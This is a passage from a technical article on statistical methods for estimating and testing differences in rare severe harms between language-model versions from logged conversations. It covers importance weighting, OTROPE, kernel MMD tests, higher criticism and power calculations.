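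Landesberg and Narayan's results show that a high effective sample size doesn't guarantee that the estimates will rank model versions correctly. They replaced the raw weights with smoother ones that depend only on a grader's score of the reply. This raised the effective sample size from below 1% to between 82% and 95% for the three genuinely different configurations, and the typical error in estimated quality fell from 0.16 to 0.025. Yet the estimates put pairs of configurations in the right order only 47% of the time, slightly below chance. Nearly uniform weights give nearly the same estimate for every new version. When the versions are of similar quality, that estimate is close to the truth on average, but it is useless for telling them apart.

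They blame poor coverage, because only 19% of the old model's replies fell in the region that holds 90% of the larger model's replies. Their lower bound on the standard error multiplies a coverage penalty by a penalty for mismatch inside that region. But the coverage penalty is $0.9/\sqrt{0.19} \approx 2.1$, while they report a total inflation of 24. Most of the inflation would therefore have to come from the mismatch, meaning that density ratios vary widely even among replies typical of the new model.

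### Replacing the text with a coarse action

Another way to shrink the ratios is to record only the category of each reply instead of its exact wording. The crisis-line example does this, since "referral" and "casual reply" each cover many texts. If $c(a)$ is the category of reply $a$, the ratio becomes $\pi(c \mid x)/\pi_0(c \mid x)$. This is the average of the full ratio over the old version's replies in that category, so its second moment is no larger than the full ratio's.

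The health-coaching study, *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, classified each turn by one of four tool choices and one of two styles, giving eight possible actions. It capped the ratios at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. A policy of always using a tool had the best estimated total reward, but it lowered both satisfaction and the objective score for users with low health literacy and high confidence, a harm not visible in the average. However, the study had seven users spread over four groups, so that subgroup may be one or two people.

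Coarse actions add the assumption that, within a category, both versions' replies lead to the same outcomes. This was reasonable for the health coach, because the compared policies differed only in tool and style while the model that wrote the text stayed the same. A developer who replaces the model changes the text itself, which the categories leave out. Suppose that in the original crisis-line example, with ratios of 0.67 and 4, casual replies from the new version lead to harm 3% of the time rather than 1%. The estimate would still be 46 harms per 10,000 conversations, but the true figure would be 126.

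### Matching replies by meaning

Text embeddings offer something between exact wording and a handful of categories. Two versions may never write the same 500 tokens but often say much the same thing, so their replies can overlap as vectors even when they don't overlap as strings. *OTROPE* builds an estimator on this idea, in five steps:

1. Collect $n$ replies from the old version with human labels $g_i$, and $N$ unlabelled replies from the new version to prompts of the same kind.
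2. Score all of them with a predictor $\hat g$, such as a group of language-model graders.
3. Turn each prompt–reply pair into a vector.
4. Choose weights $v_i \ge 0$ on the old replies, adding up to 1, that make the weighted old vectors as close as possible in Wasserstein distance to the new ones.
5. Return the average prediction for the new replies plus a weighted correction:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N \hat g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,\big(g_i - \hat g(z_i)\big).$$

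Here $z_i$ is an old prompt–reply pair and $\tilde z_j$ is a new one. The formula has the same form as the doubly robust estimator, with $v_i$ in place of the density ratio. Step 4 is an optimal transport problem. Because the weights are not fixed in advance, the exact solution assigns each new reply's share, $1/N$, to the nearest old reply. The published implementation smooths this matching to make it easier to compute.

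The estimator is consistent if the old version's vectors cover the region of the new version's and if the residual $g - \hat g$ is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a constant times the distance between two vectors. With a further condition on how densely the old replies fill that region, the error is of order

$$N^{-1/2} + n^{-1/d_0} + N^{-1/d},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $d_0$ is the number of dimensions the old replies effectively fill. On two data sets of real replies $d_0$ came out at about 24 and 29. With the constant at 1 and $d_0 = 24$, the middle term is 0.51 for 10 million records, and halving it would take about 17 million times as many. There is a second guarantee, which makes the method doubly robust: if the predictor's largest error on any reply shrinks to zero, the estimate converges whatever the weights are.

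The experimental results were much better than these rates suggest. The task was to predict how often people would prefer a new model's reply to an opponent's, using 1,400 to 1,600 labelled comparisons from older or weaker models. The table gives the average absolute error when a small trained network combined the graders' scores.

| New model | True win rate | Weighting | Doubly robust | *OTROPE* |
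|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.755 | 0.414 | 0.088 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.607 | 0.272 | 0.065 | 0.010 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.843 | 0.273 | 0.125 | 0.103 |

Weighting and the doubly robust estimator were at a disadvantage because they had to use density ratios estimated by a classifier, which a developer with stored probabilities wouldn't need to do. Even the smallest error, 0.01, is 1,000 times a harm rate of one in 100,000. The labels were also judgements of the text itself, whereas an injury depends partly on the user, which adds noise that the theorems don't account for.

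*OTROPE* and kernel regression both use outcomes from similar replies, but they behave differently when no logged reply is similar. In the earlier example with logged pairs at 0 and 1 and a new pair at 5, kernel regression predicted practically no harm. Nearest-neighbour matching would give the record at 1 a weight of 1, however far away it is, and copy its residual. The transport weights are never negative, so they can't produce a harm rate of −26% as the regression did. They also can't extend a trend beyond the data.

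Neither answer is very reliable, and the distance to the nearest logged reply is a warning sign that is easy to compute. On the Chatbot Arena data, new replies were about as close to a logged reply as to another new one. On the data with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they were nearly six times as far away, and the errors were larger.

### When one digit makes a reply dangerous

A small distance is reassuring only if similar texts have similar consequences. Suppose the old version always recommends 500 mg of a drug, and one conversation in 100,000 ends in severe harm. The new version writes 5,000 mg in one reply out of 1,000, and 5% of the users who read that are severely harmed. Its true harm rate is then about 6 in 100,000. If replies with the two doses have almost the same vector, every overdose reply is closely matched to harmless 500 mg replies, and an estimate that relies on matching alone stays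 at 1 in 100,000. The usual diagnostics miss this error because the distances are small and the effective sample size is high.

Embedding models confuse texts in this way. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 of them in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, using 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For example, if the question was who owns over 15% of a company, one answer might give an investor a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model reached about 70% when the numbers were percentages.

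*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested whether 24 models give closer vectors to closer weights, lengths, volumes and times. It used a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The correlation averaged 0.36 and was lowest for weights. In two widely used models, the vector for 2.5 kilograms was closer to the one for 7.5 kilograms than to the one for 3 kilograms. The model behind most of the *OTROPE* experiments scored 0.39. Learning from examples which vector entries to emphasise raised the average on held-out pairs only from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that tuning the kernel may not fix the problem.

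The win-rate experiments were unlikely to expose this weakness, because subtle differences in meaning evidently mattered little for predicting which reply people prefer. Errors stayed broadly comparable when the researchers replaced the neural embedding with word counts. In their simulations, they gave the method a vector that already contained the one direction in which responses affected the outcome. A developer could similarly add the dose in milligrams as its own entry in the vector, but this works only for dangers someone has anticipated.

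The predictor is a better defence. *OTROPE* needs only the residual to be smooth. If the grader predicts a 5% chance of harm for a reply containing "5,000 mg", the estimate comes close to 6 in 100,000 even if the embedding doesn't distinguish that dose from 500 mg. On one data set, the average error was 0.256 with the predictor alone, 0.258 with matching alone and 0.071 with both. But if the grader also fails to account for the extra zero, the correction can't fix the error, because all the neighbouring records are ordinary 500 mg replies for which the grader's predictions were right.

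## How are two versions' harm distributions tested for a difference?

An estimated MMD is almost never zero, even if two versions cause identical harms, because the estimated embeddings contain noise. A hypothesis test checks whether the estimate is larger than noise alone would explain. The null hypothesis is that both versions have the same harm distribution,

$$H_0: P_\pi = P_0,$$

and the alternative is that the distributions differ in any way at all. With a characteristic kernel, $H_0$ is true exactly when the MMD is zero. An analyst rejects $H_0$ when a test statistic exceeds a threshold, set so that false alarms occur at most, say, 5% of the time.

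### Why the plain MMD has no standard threshold

Let $\hat\Delta = \hat\mu_\pi - \hat\mu_0$ be the estimated difference between the embeddings. Under the null hypothesis $\hat\Delta$ is pure noise, and its squared length adds up the squared noise in every direction of the kernel's feature space. For a large log of $n$ records,

$$n\|\hat\Delta\|^2 \approx \sum_i \lambda_i Z_i^2,$$

where the $Z_i$ are independent standard normal variables and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the noise in direction $i$. Statisticians call such a statistic degenerate. The $\lambda_i$ depend on the kernel, the unknown harm distribution and, for logged data, the density ratios, so the threshold depends on all of these too. If the noise lies in a single direction with $\lambda = 1$, the sum exceeds 3.84 in 5% of cases. If the same total noise is spread evenly over ten directions, the 5% threshold is 1.83.

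The usual test is a permutation test. The analyst pools the outcomes of two groups, shuffles them into new groups at random, and recomputes the MMD, typically 100 to 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of the recomputed values becomes the threshold for declaring a difference. This works well for two observed groups but is slow, because each round compares every pair of outcomes. A log also has only one group of outcomes, and for a doubly robust statistic the analyst might have to refit the outcome model after every shuffle.

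### Checking one half of the log against the other

Kim and Ramdas, in *Dimension-agnostic inference using cross U-statistics* (2020), developed a test that doesn't need permutations. The analyst splits the records into halves A and B and estimates the difference between the embeddings separately in each half. The test uses the inner product of the two estimates, $\langle \hat\Delta_A, \hat\Delta_B \rangle$, instead of the squared length of a single estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, the expected value of this product is the squared MMD, which is zero under the null hypothesis.

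Its distribution is much simpler than that of the plain MMD. Write $\hat\Delta_A$ as the average of one vector $\varphi_i$ per record. The inner product is then an average of ordinary numbers, $f_i = \langle \varphi_i, \hat\Delta_B \rangle$. With half B held fixed, these numbers are independent of each other, and under the null hypothesis their mean is zero. Dividing their average by its standard error gives

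$$T = \frac{\sqrt{m}\,\bar f}{S},$$

where $S$ is the standard deviation of the $f_i$. By the central limit theorem, $T$ is approximately standard normal whatever $\hat\Delta_B$ turned out to be. The $\lambda_i$ no longer matter, and the 5% threshold is always 1.645. Only large positive values count as evidence, because two estimates of a real difference tend to point the same way.

The vector $\hat\Delta_B$ is an estimated witness function, so the analyst uses one half of the log to guess which outcomes the new version makes more common and the other half to check the guess. Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022) developed the method for two observed samples in *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test*. Their test was hundreds of times faster than a permutation test but lost about a factor of $\sqrt 2$ in power because it uses only half of the pairwise comparisons.

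The two halves must be independent. If one person's conversations are in both, the two estimates share some noise, and their inner product tends to be positive even when the versions are equally harmful. A developer should therefore put all of a user's conversations in the same half.

### The doubly robust test, step by step

The 2018 test by Muandet and colleagues used known treatment probabilities and permutations. Fawkes, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Doubly Robust Kernel Statistics for Testing Distributional Treatment Effects*, replaced the weighted embeddings with doubly robust ones and designed a permutation scheme to suit them. They did not prove that false alarms stay at the chosen rate. Martinez-Taboada, Ramdas and Kennedy (2023), in *An Efficient Doubly-Robust Test for the Kernel Treatment Effect*, proved this for a new test that applies the split to doubly robust embeddings. Both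 papers compare two treatments. Zenati and colleagues extended the split test to any two policies, which is necessary for comparing model versions.

When one of the two policies is the old version itself, their test works as follows:

1. Split the log into halves. In each half, fit an outcome model $\hat\mu$ and, unless the developer recorded them, a model of the old version's response probabilities.
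2. For every record, compute the vector
$$\varphi_i = (w_i - 1)\big(k(\cdot, y_i) - \hat\mu(x_i, a_i)\big) + \sum_a \big[\pi(a \mid x_i) - \pi_0(a \mid x_i)\big]\hat\mu(x_i, a).$$
3. For each record in the first half, average the inner products of $\varphi_i$ with all the vectors from the second half. This gives $f_i$.
4. Compute $T = \sqrt{m}\,\bar f / S$.
5. Compute the p-value $1 - \Phi(T)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, and reject the null hypothesis if it is at most 0.05.

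The vector in step 2 is the record's contribution to the doubly robust estimate for the new version, minus its contribution to the estimate for the old one. A response that both versions give equally often has $w_i = 1$, so its outcome drops out of the first term. Each $\varphi_i$ is a weighted sum of the features of logged outcomes, so computing the inner products requires only kernel values. If each half has 5,000 records and the $f_i$ have a mean of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.07, then $T \approx 2.0$ and the p-value is about 0.02.

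The test needs a stronger condition than the estimator does. Its false-alarm rate is correct only if the product of the two models' errors shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, which is the condition Martinez-Taboada and colleagues state. The theorem of Zenati and colleagues allows a product of exactly that order, which would let the bias be as large as the noise. Using recorded response probabilities avoids this problem.

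Both theorems also require the average of $\|\varphi\|^4$ to be finite, but for long replies it can be finite and still very large. In the earlier example where two versions choose between two words at each of 1,000 positions, the fourth power of the density ratio averages about $2 \times 10^{25}$. One record with a huge ratio can then dominate both $\bar f$ and $S$, so the normal approximation may be poor for any log a developer could collect.

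Zenati and colleagues tried the test on simulated data with five context variables, a numerical action and an outcome that depended linearly on both. They ran 100 repetitions with samples of up to 400 records. The test detected differences more often than a permutation test based on weighting, both when the policies' average actions differed and when one policy mixed two opposite shifts that left the average unchanged. With 400 records, it took about 0.025 seconds, while the permutation test took about 4 seconds for 10,000 permutations. When they skipped the split and used every record on both sides, the statistic was no longer normally distributed and the false-alarm rate was wrong.

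The simulation's conditions were favourable, since the linear regression used to estimate the old policy had the correct form. The check of the false-alarm rate is also hard to interpret. The two policies were identical, so the formula gives $\varphi_i = 0$ for every record and $T = 0/0$. The paper nevertheless reports a bell curve, so some other randomness must have entered the calculation, perhaps from sampling actions separately for each policy. The simulation did not include two versions that write different replies but cause the same harms, and a developer needs to know the false-alarm rate in that case.

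### Logs from a system that kept changing

These tests assume that the old version's policy stayed the same while the log accumulated. In practice, developers change the policy in response to the harms they see. If a cluster of harms one week leads to a stricter system prompt the next, the policy behind the later records depends on earlier outcomes.

*Kernel Treatment Effects with Adaptively Collected Data* (Zenati, Bozkurt and Gretton, 2026; first released in October 2025) shows that adaptive data collection can make the test unreliable. In its example, a system chooses at random between two equally good actions for 15 rounds, then chooses whichever did better with 99.9% probability. Over 500 runs of 700 rounds each, the ordinary split test was visibly miscalibrated, even though the analysts knew the probability of every choice.

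The remedy is to learn the witness function on one part of the log, project the vectors from the other part onto it, and divide each projected value by a standard deviation estimated only from earlier records. In 200 simulations based on data from 908 infants in a health study, the test detected every change in outcomes, including changes that left the mean unchanged. Two methods designed for means detected changes of that kind only 4.5% to 8.5% of the time. The method compares two actions from a discrete set, and neither action may become rare too quickly. It could be used to compare two prompts that a system switched between in a log, but not to compare whole replies.

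### Finding the outcomes that differ

A rejection by any of these tests gives no indication of where the distributions differ. Zenati and Gretton (2026), in *Semiparametric Efficient Test for Interpretable Distributional Treatment Effects*, address this by extending the method of Jitkrittum and colleagues, who compared embeddings at a few chosen locations, to logged data with two treatments. A location is a possible outcome, such as a particular message. Let $d_V$ be the list of witness values at a set of locations $V$, and $\Sigma_V$ the covariance matrix of the doubly robust contributions that individual records make to it. Their test, DR-ME, chooses the locations that maximise an estimate of

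$$d_V^\top (\Sigma_V + \tau I)^{-1} d_V,$$

where $\tau$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The inverse matrix favours locations where the difference is large relative to its noise, and it discourages choosing two locations that carry the same information.

The analyst divides the log into three parts, one each for fitting the models, choosing the locations and running the test. On the last part, the analyst computes the same expression with $\tau$ close to zero and multiplies it by the number of records. The resulting statistic has a chi-square distribution under the null hypothesis. For two locations, the 5% threshold is 5.99.

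In one experiment, the treatment placed rare clusters of outcomes in two small regions. Zenati and Gretton chose two locations from 80 candidates and repeated the experiment 200 times at a significance level of 0.05. The table shows the power for three ways of choosing the locations.

| Choice of locations | 5 dimensions | 25 dimensions | 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference relative to noise | 0.940 | 0.760 | 0.660 |
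| Largest raw difference | 0.135 | 0.380 | 0.500 |
| Random | 0.100 | 0.295 | 0.280 |

False-alarm rates were close to 5% for all three. In a second experiment, the treatment occasionally added severe patches of fluid to retinal scans without changing the average image. The location the search found was an image highlighting the affected region.

For conversations, the candidate locations could be logged messages, but a test at two locations can miss a difference that appears elsewhere. Choosing the locations and running the test on the same records produced too many false alarms, so the developer has to split the log between the two steps.

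### Learning the kernel from the log

The test of Leman and colleagues, from October 2026, learns the kernel itself. For each kernel $k$ they consider the ratio

$$J_k = \frac{\mathrm{MMD}_k^2}{s_k}, \qquad s_k^2 = \mathrm{Var}\big(\langle \Delta, \varphi \rangle\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference between the embeddings. The test statistic $T$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}\,J_k$, so doubling the ratio has the same effect as collecting four times as many records. They train a neural network to turn outcomes into vectors, apply a Gaussian kernel to those vectors, and adjust the network to maximise an estimate of $J_k$. The final kernel also includes a conventional characteristic kernel with a guaranteed minimum weight, which keeps the mixture characteristic.

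Separate data are used to train the kernel, select its best version and run the test. The main experiments use a sample size of 1,500 and a significance level of 0.05, with 20 training runs and 200 test sets per run. The table gives the test's power for some of the image and graph outcomes.

| Outcome | Fixed Gaussian kernel | Gaussian kernel with optimised width | Learned kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
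| Chest X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.156 | 0.158 | 0.928 |
| Retinal scans, small deposits | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.371 |
| Code repaired by a language model | 0.968 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| Contact networks in an epidemic | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.962 |

In the text experiments, the learned kernel's test power was 0.809 on oncology notes, 0.939 on clinical notes and 0.449 on film reviews. The learned kernel improved on the Gaussian kernels by a large margin for both kinds of notes and by a smaller one for the reviews. False-alarm rates ranged from 4.8% to 6.3% across the image, text and graph experiments.

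The text results are encouraging for common changes but weak evidence about harm. A language model wrote each document in one of three tones, and the treatment affected which tone it used. That difference probably shows up in a large share of the documents.

The training criterion also favors whichever difference is easiest to detect, which may be a rise in thank-you messages rather than in harms. DR-ME's search for locations has the same weakness. Leaving out harmless conversations would help, but the running example has only 100 harms, and splitting them equally among training, selection and testing would leave about 33 for each.

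### A test of whether two models write the same text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied MMD to the output of language models. Companies that host open-weight models sometimes alter them, for example by quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. Customers can't see such changes, but they can collect replies from the hosted model and from the original weights and test whether the two distributions match.

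The test's kernel is zero for replies to different prompts. For two replies to the same prompt, it counts the positions where both have the same token. This kernel isn't characteristic, so the test can't detect every difference, but with small samples it had more power than with two kernels that can in principle detect any difference. The main experiments used 25 prompts built from Wikipedia text and replies of up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten replies per prompt from each source, the median power against quantized and watermarked models was 77.4%, although the test was much less likely to detect a change to 16-bit precision. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

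In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 hosted versions of four Llama models at nine companies. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test flagged 11 versions, including all of Perplexity's. One of Perplexity's versions was about as far from the original Llama model as GPT-3.5-Turbo was.

These tests were much easier to run than a test of harms from logs. Gao and colleagues could draw new replies from both sources, so they needed neither density ratios nor an outcome model, and they could find the threshold by simulation. A developer can compare two versions' replies this way before release, but this doesn't measure what happens to users. Like the substring kernel, their kernel compares wording rather than meaning, and even one extra word at the start of a harmless reply shifts every position after it.

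Other kernels would make the test measure harm more directly. Gao and colleagues point out that if the only feature is whether a reply passes an automatic check, the test compares pass rates. If that check were a harm grader, the test would compare how often the two versions give harmful replies.

### What does a rejection mean for a release?

A customer checking a hosted model has good reason to think the null hypothesis might be true, since an honest host serves the original model. The null hypothesis is almost certainly false for a new version, because developers release new versions to change something and users will respond at least slightly differently. Whether the test rejects it then depends largely on the amount of data. With 5 million observed outcomes from each version, a rise from 10% to 10.1% in the share of users who say thank you is more than five standard errors.

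A large MMD may have little to do with what the developer cares about. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of models with the difference in their accuracy on a set of programming problems, and found only a moderate relationship ($R^2 = 0.39$). Some pairs had a large MMD but almost equal accuracy, often because both models failed nearly every problem in different ways. The test could also reject the hypothesis of equal distributions because the new version eliminated severe harms. After a rejection, the developer should therefore check the witness function and the most heavily weighted harmful records before deciding whether to delay the release.

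A failure to reject can be even less informative. In the experiment on retinal scans with small deposits, the test with a fixed kernel failed to reject 94.9% of the time when the distributions differed and 94.2% of the time when they were the same, so a failure to reject gave practically no evidence about whether they differed. With the learned kernel, the rates were 62.9% and 94.2%, so a failure to reject was weak evidence that the distributions were the same.

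The developer needs a power calculation before treating a failure to reject as evidence that the new version is not more harmful. The developer first chooses the smallest increase in harm that should stop a release, then simulates many logs in which the new version causes exactly that increase, with realistic density ratios, and counts how often the test rejects. A failure to reject on the real log is fairly strong evidence against an increase of that size if the test rejects in 95% of the simulations, but almost no evidence if it rejects in 10%. The calculation assumes that the developer settled on the new version before testing, because someone who keeps revising a candidate until the test stops rejecting will sometimes succeed by chance.

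The developer can also reverse the hypotheses, so that the null hypothesis is that the new version's harm rate exceeds the old version's by at least some tolerated margin. The developer releases the new version only if the test rejects it. Too little data in the log then delays the release, whereas under the usual null hypothesis it leads to approval.

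## Does a comparison of whole distributions notice a rare severe harm?

A developer can do much of the power calculation for rare harms on paper. It can start by assuming that it observes outcomes from both versions, so that no density ratio adds noise. A harm that is hard to detect in this easier case is even harder to detect from the old version's log alone.

### A small difference in ordinary noise

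Let the new version's outcomes have the same distribution as the old version's, except that a fraction $e$ of conversations now end in a new harm. If $H$ is the distribution of that harm, then

$$P_\pi = (1-e)P_0 + eH.$$

An embedding is an average, so the embedding of a mixture is the same mixture of embeddings. Subtracting $\mu_0$ gives

$$\mu_\pi - \mu_0 = e(\mu_H - \mu_0), \qquad \mathrm{MMD} = e\,\|\mu_H - \mu_0\|.$$

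Under a Gaussian kernel all similarities lie between 0 and 1, so $\|\mu_H - \mu_0\|^2 = \|\mu_H\|^2 + \|\mu_0\|^2 - 2\langle \mu_H, \mu_0\rangle$ is at most 2. The MMD is therefore at most $\sqrt 2\, e$. For a harm in one conversation in 100,000, $e = 10^{-5}$, which gives the earlier bound of 0.000014. This bound doesn't depend on the harm's severity, so it is the same for a lost afternoon and a death.

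The noise depends on $v = 1 - \mathbb{E}[k(Y, Y')]$, the numerator in the earlier formula for an embedding's expected squared error. If two random outcomes are usually dissimilar, as with free text, $v$ is close to 1. Then, with $n$ records from each version, the squared noise in the difference is about $2/n$, while the squared signal is at most $2e^2$. The noise falls to that maximum at about $n = 1/e^2$, which is 10 billion records for $e = 1/100{,}000$.

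An analyst can subtract the expected size of the noise, so only its fluctuations can hide the harm. If the noise is spread evenly over 200 directions of the feature space, these fluctuations are about a tenth of the noise's average size, and roughly 1.6 billion records give an even chance of detection. Subtracting the expected noise reduces the number of records needed by a constant factor, but a harm that is ten times rarer still requires a hundred times as many records.

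Someone who knew which harm to look for would need far fewer conversations. The chance that $n$ conversations contain no case of that harm is $(1-e)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/e$, or 300,000.

Some statisticians want a kernel to ignore rare extremes. *Directional Kernel Mean Difference* (2026) introduces a bounded kernel statistic for comparing two samples and tests it on 500 draws from each of two slightly shifted normal distributions. Replacing up to five of the points with extreme outliers made the ordinary difference in means useless, while the kernel statistic stayed stable. The paper describes the outliers as "numerically harmless". This stability is useful when the outliers are measurement errors, but not when they are injuries that the comparison should detect.

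An unbounded kernel gives extreme outcomes more influence, but it still needs large samples to detect a difference in the tails. *Attention Kernels for Learning Maps Between Heavy-Tailed Measures* (Hargenrader, Calvello and Chen, 2026) examines the energy distance, an MMD whose kernel is built from the plain distance between outcomes. It compares pairs of distributions that are identical up to a chosen quantile and differ only in how quickly the tail beyond it falls away. With the smallest samples, the energy distance hardly changed as one tail became lighter than the other. It was reliably lowest for matching tails only when the samples were largest. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (2026), which evaluates generative models on data such as wildfires, uses a Gaussian-kernel MMD for overall fit and plots separate curves for the tails.

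### When harmless outcomes are all alike

The figure of 10 billion applies when $v$ is close to 1. If nearly every outcome is the same "no harm", two random outcomes are almost always identical, so $v$ is close to 0 and the noise shrinks along with the signal.

With only two outcomes, the kernel test is a counting test. Take the earlier kernel on harm categories, and let $\hat p_0$ and $\hat p_\pi$ be the observed harm rates. When the harm rate differs by some amount, the no-harm rate differs by the same amount in the opposite direction, so

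$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = 2(\hat p_\pi - \hat p_0)^2.$$

Using a Gaussian kernel on two severity scores changes only the factor 2. A permutation test at the 5% level rejects once six cases of the harm have appeared, all under the new version, because the chance that all six occur under the same version is $2/2^6$, or about 3%. An even chance of detection requires about 570,000 records from each version, and a 95% chance requires just over a million from each.

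If some users end the conversation with a thank-you message, these messages form a third category. They are equally common under both versions, but their count varies from sample to sample, which adds noise to the MMD. The new harm still occurs once in 100,000 conversations, and only under the new version.

| Share of conversations ending in thanks | Records from each version for an even chance of detection |
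|---|---|
| 0 | 570,000 |
| 0.01% | 7.7 million |
| 1% | 760 million |
| 10% | 6.9 billion |

A developer who counted only the new harm would need 570,000 records in every row. The dilution therefore comes from harmless variation, and free text has a lot of it.

Widening the kernel can reduce that variation without improving the test. Wolfer and Alquier (2022), in *Variance-Aware Estimation of Kernel Mean Embedding*, show that the embedding's error can shrink as fast as $1/n$ if the width grows quickly enough with the sample size, but they warn that the distance then becomes less informative. For severity scores, a very wide Gaussian kernel gives an MMD close to the difference in means divided by the width. Widening it further shrinks the MMD and its sampling noise by the same factor, so the test is no more likely to detect a difference.

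### Reading a harm rate off the embedding

The reproducing property seems to offer a way around the test. If $f$ is a function that equals 1 for severe outcomes and 0 for all others, the harm rate is its mean, $\langle f, \mu_P \rangle$. The standard guarantee for such a mean is

$$|\langle f, \hat\mu_P - \mu_P\rangle| \le \|f\|\,\|\hat\mu_P - \mu_P\|.$$

Under a Gaussian kernel, $|f(y)| \le \|f\|$, so a function that reaches 1 has a norm of at least 1. With 10 million records of varied outcomes, the guarantee therefore allows an error of about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the harm rate in the running example.

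The bound is loose because it covers every function in the unit ball at once, including the one with the largest error in that sample. For one function fixed in advance, the typical error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the harm rate. With $p = 1/100{,}000$ and 10 million records, the typical error is $1/1{,}000{,}000$, or 10 records on an expected count of 100 harms.

A Gaussian kernel's function space doesn't contain a sharp threshold such as "severity 7 or more". Functions in that space are analytic, so their values on any short interval determine their values everywhere. A function in the space that is 0 at every severity below 7 is therefore also 0 above 7.

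Smooth substitutes also give weight to harmless outcomes. The similarity to a score of 8 under a kernel of width 2 is 1 at a score of 8 and 0.32 at a score of 5. If 1% of conversations score 5, they add 0.0032 to the estimate, more than 300 times what the severe harms add. A steeper function would give these outcomes less weight, but it has a larger norm, and the error bound grows in proportion to the norm. Any function that is 0 at a score of 6 and 1 at a score of 7 has a norm of at least 2.1 at width 2 and at least 20 at width 20.

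The developer can avoid the problem by adding up the weights of the harmful records, as in the earlier estimators. With observed outcomes, that sum is the number of harmful records divided by $n$. The sum doesn't use the kernel on outcomes, so a convergence rate for the embedding doesn't guarantee that the sum is accurate.

### Giving harmless outcomes less weight

Weather forecasters have a similar problem with floods, which matter much more than the ordinary wet days that fill their records. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022) adapt kernels to focus a comparison on high-impact outcomes in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*. Their methods also apply to comparing model versions because the difference between two distributions under one of their kernel scores is, under mild conditions, a squared MMD.

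Threshold weighting replaces every outcome below a threshold with the same point before applying the kernel. For conversations, a thank-you message, a follow-up question and a closed window would all become "no harm". In the example with thank-you messages, this brings the required number of records back to 570,000.

Vertical re-scaling is a gentler method that multiplies the kernel by severity weights. Suppose severe harms have a weight of 1 and harmless outcomes a weight of 0.01. The MMD is then still about $e$, while the squared noise from harmless outcomes falls from $2/n$ to $0.0002/n$. The signal matches the noise at about 2 million records instead of 10 billion.

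Both methods require the developer to know in advance which outcomes are severe. If a grader mistakes an unfamiliar harm for a harmless outcome and gives it a weight of 0.01, the harm's signal shrinks a hundredfold too, and the developer again needs 10 billion records.

False alarms also make the extra harm harder to detect, because they let some harmless variation past the threshold. With one false alarm per 10,000 conversations, as in the running example, counting flagged conversations requires about 13 million records from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the extra harm.

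Allen and colleagues also discuss outcome weighting, which compares only the distribution of outcomes within the high-impact region. This would be a mistake for a release decision, because a new version that caused twice as many severe harms, in the same proportions, would look identical to the old one unless the developer separately compared how often severe harms occur.

### Tests for a few extreme outcomes

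A developer who can rank outcomes by severity but doesn't know where to set the threshold can use tests for sparse mixtures. Arias-Castro and Wang (2013), in *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, consider a sample in which a small fraction $e$ of the observations is shifted upwards. They call the problem dense if $\sqrt n\, e$ grows without limit as the sample grows, and sparse if it shrinks to zero. If a harm occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, $\sqrt n\, e$ is only 0.03 with 10 million records and reaches 1 with 10 billion.

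Arias-Castro and Wang assume that observations without an effect are symmetric about zero, for example when each patient tries two treatments and the analyst takes the difference in blood pressure. Huang (2020), in *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem*, drops the symmetry assumption and compares two separate groups, which is closer to comparing two model versions. Huang proves that two standard tests have no power in the sparse case: the Wilcoxon test, which compares ranks, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two distribution functions.

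The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test fails because the gap is noisiest near the median, and that noise hides a small gap in the tail. Higher criticism corrects this by dividing the gap at each severity by its standard deviation. With $n$ records from each version, the statistic is

$$\mathrm{HC} = \max_t \sqrt{\frac n2}\;\frac{\hat F_0(t) - \hat F_\pi(t)}{\sqrt{\hat F(t)\,(1 - \hat F(t))}},$$

where $\hat F_0(t)$ and $\hat F_\pi(t)$ are the shares of each version's outcomes with severity at most $t$, and $\hat F(t)$ is the share for both versions together.

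Suppose we log 10 million conversations with each version and observe 100 severe harms under the old version and 200 under the new one. The distribution functions then differ by 0.00001 at the severe threshold, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects at the 5% level only when the gap reaches about 0.00055. Higher criticism divides the extra 100 harms by $\sqrt{300}$, which gives 5.8. Huang shows that for large samples from identical distributions, the statistic almost always stays below $\sqrt{3 \log\log n}$, which is about 2.9 here. Such limits can be inaccurate in finite samples, so an analyst should find the rejection threshold by simulation.

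Older tests use similar weights. *Body and Tail* (2018), a paper on risk management, starts from the squared gap between two distribution functions, averaged over all values. Weighting both tails of this average heavily gives the Anderson–Darling test. The paper recommends weighting only one tail when an analyst wants to study that tail, because a mixed weight can obscure it. A developer interested in severe harms would weight the upper tail.

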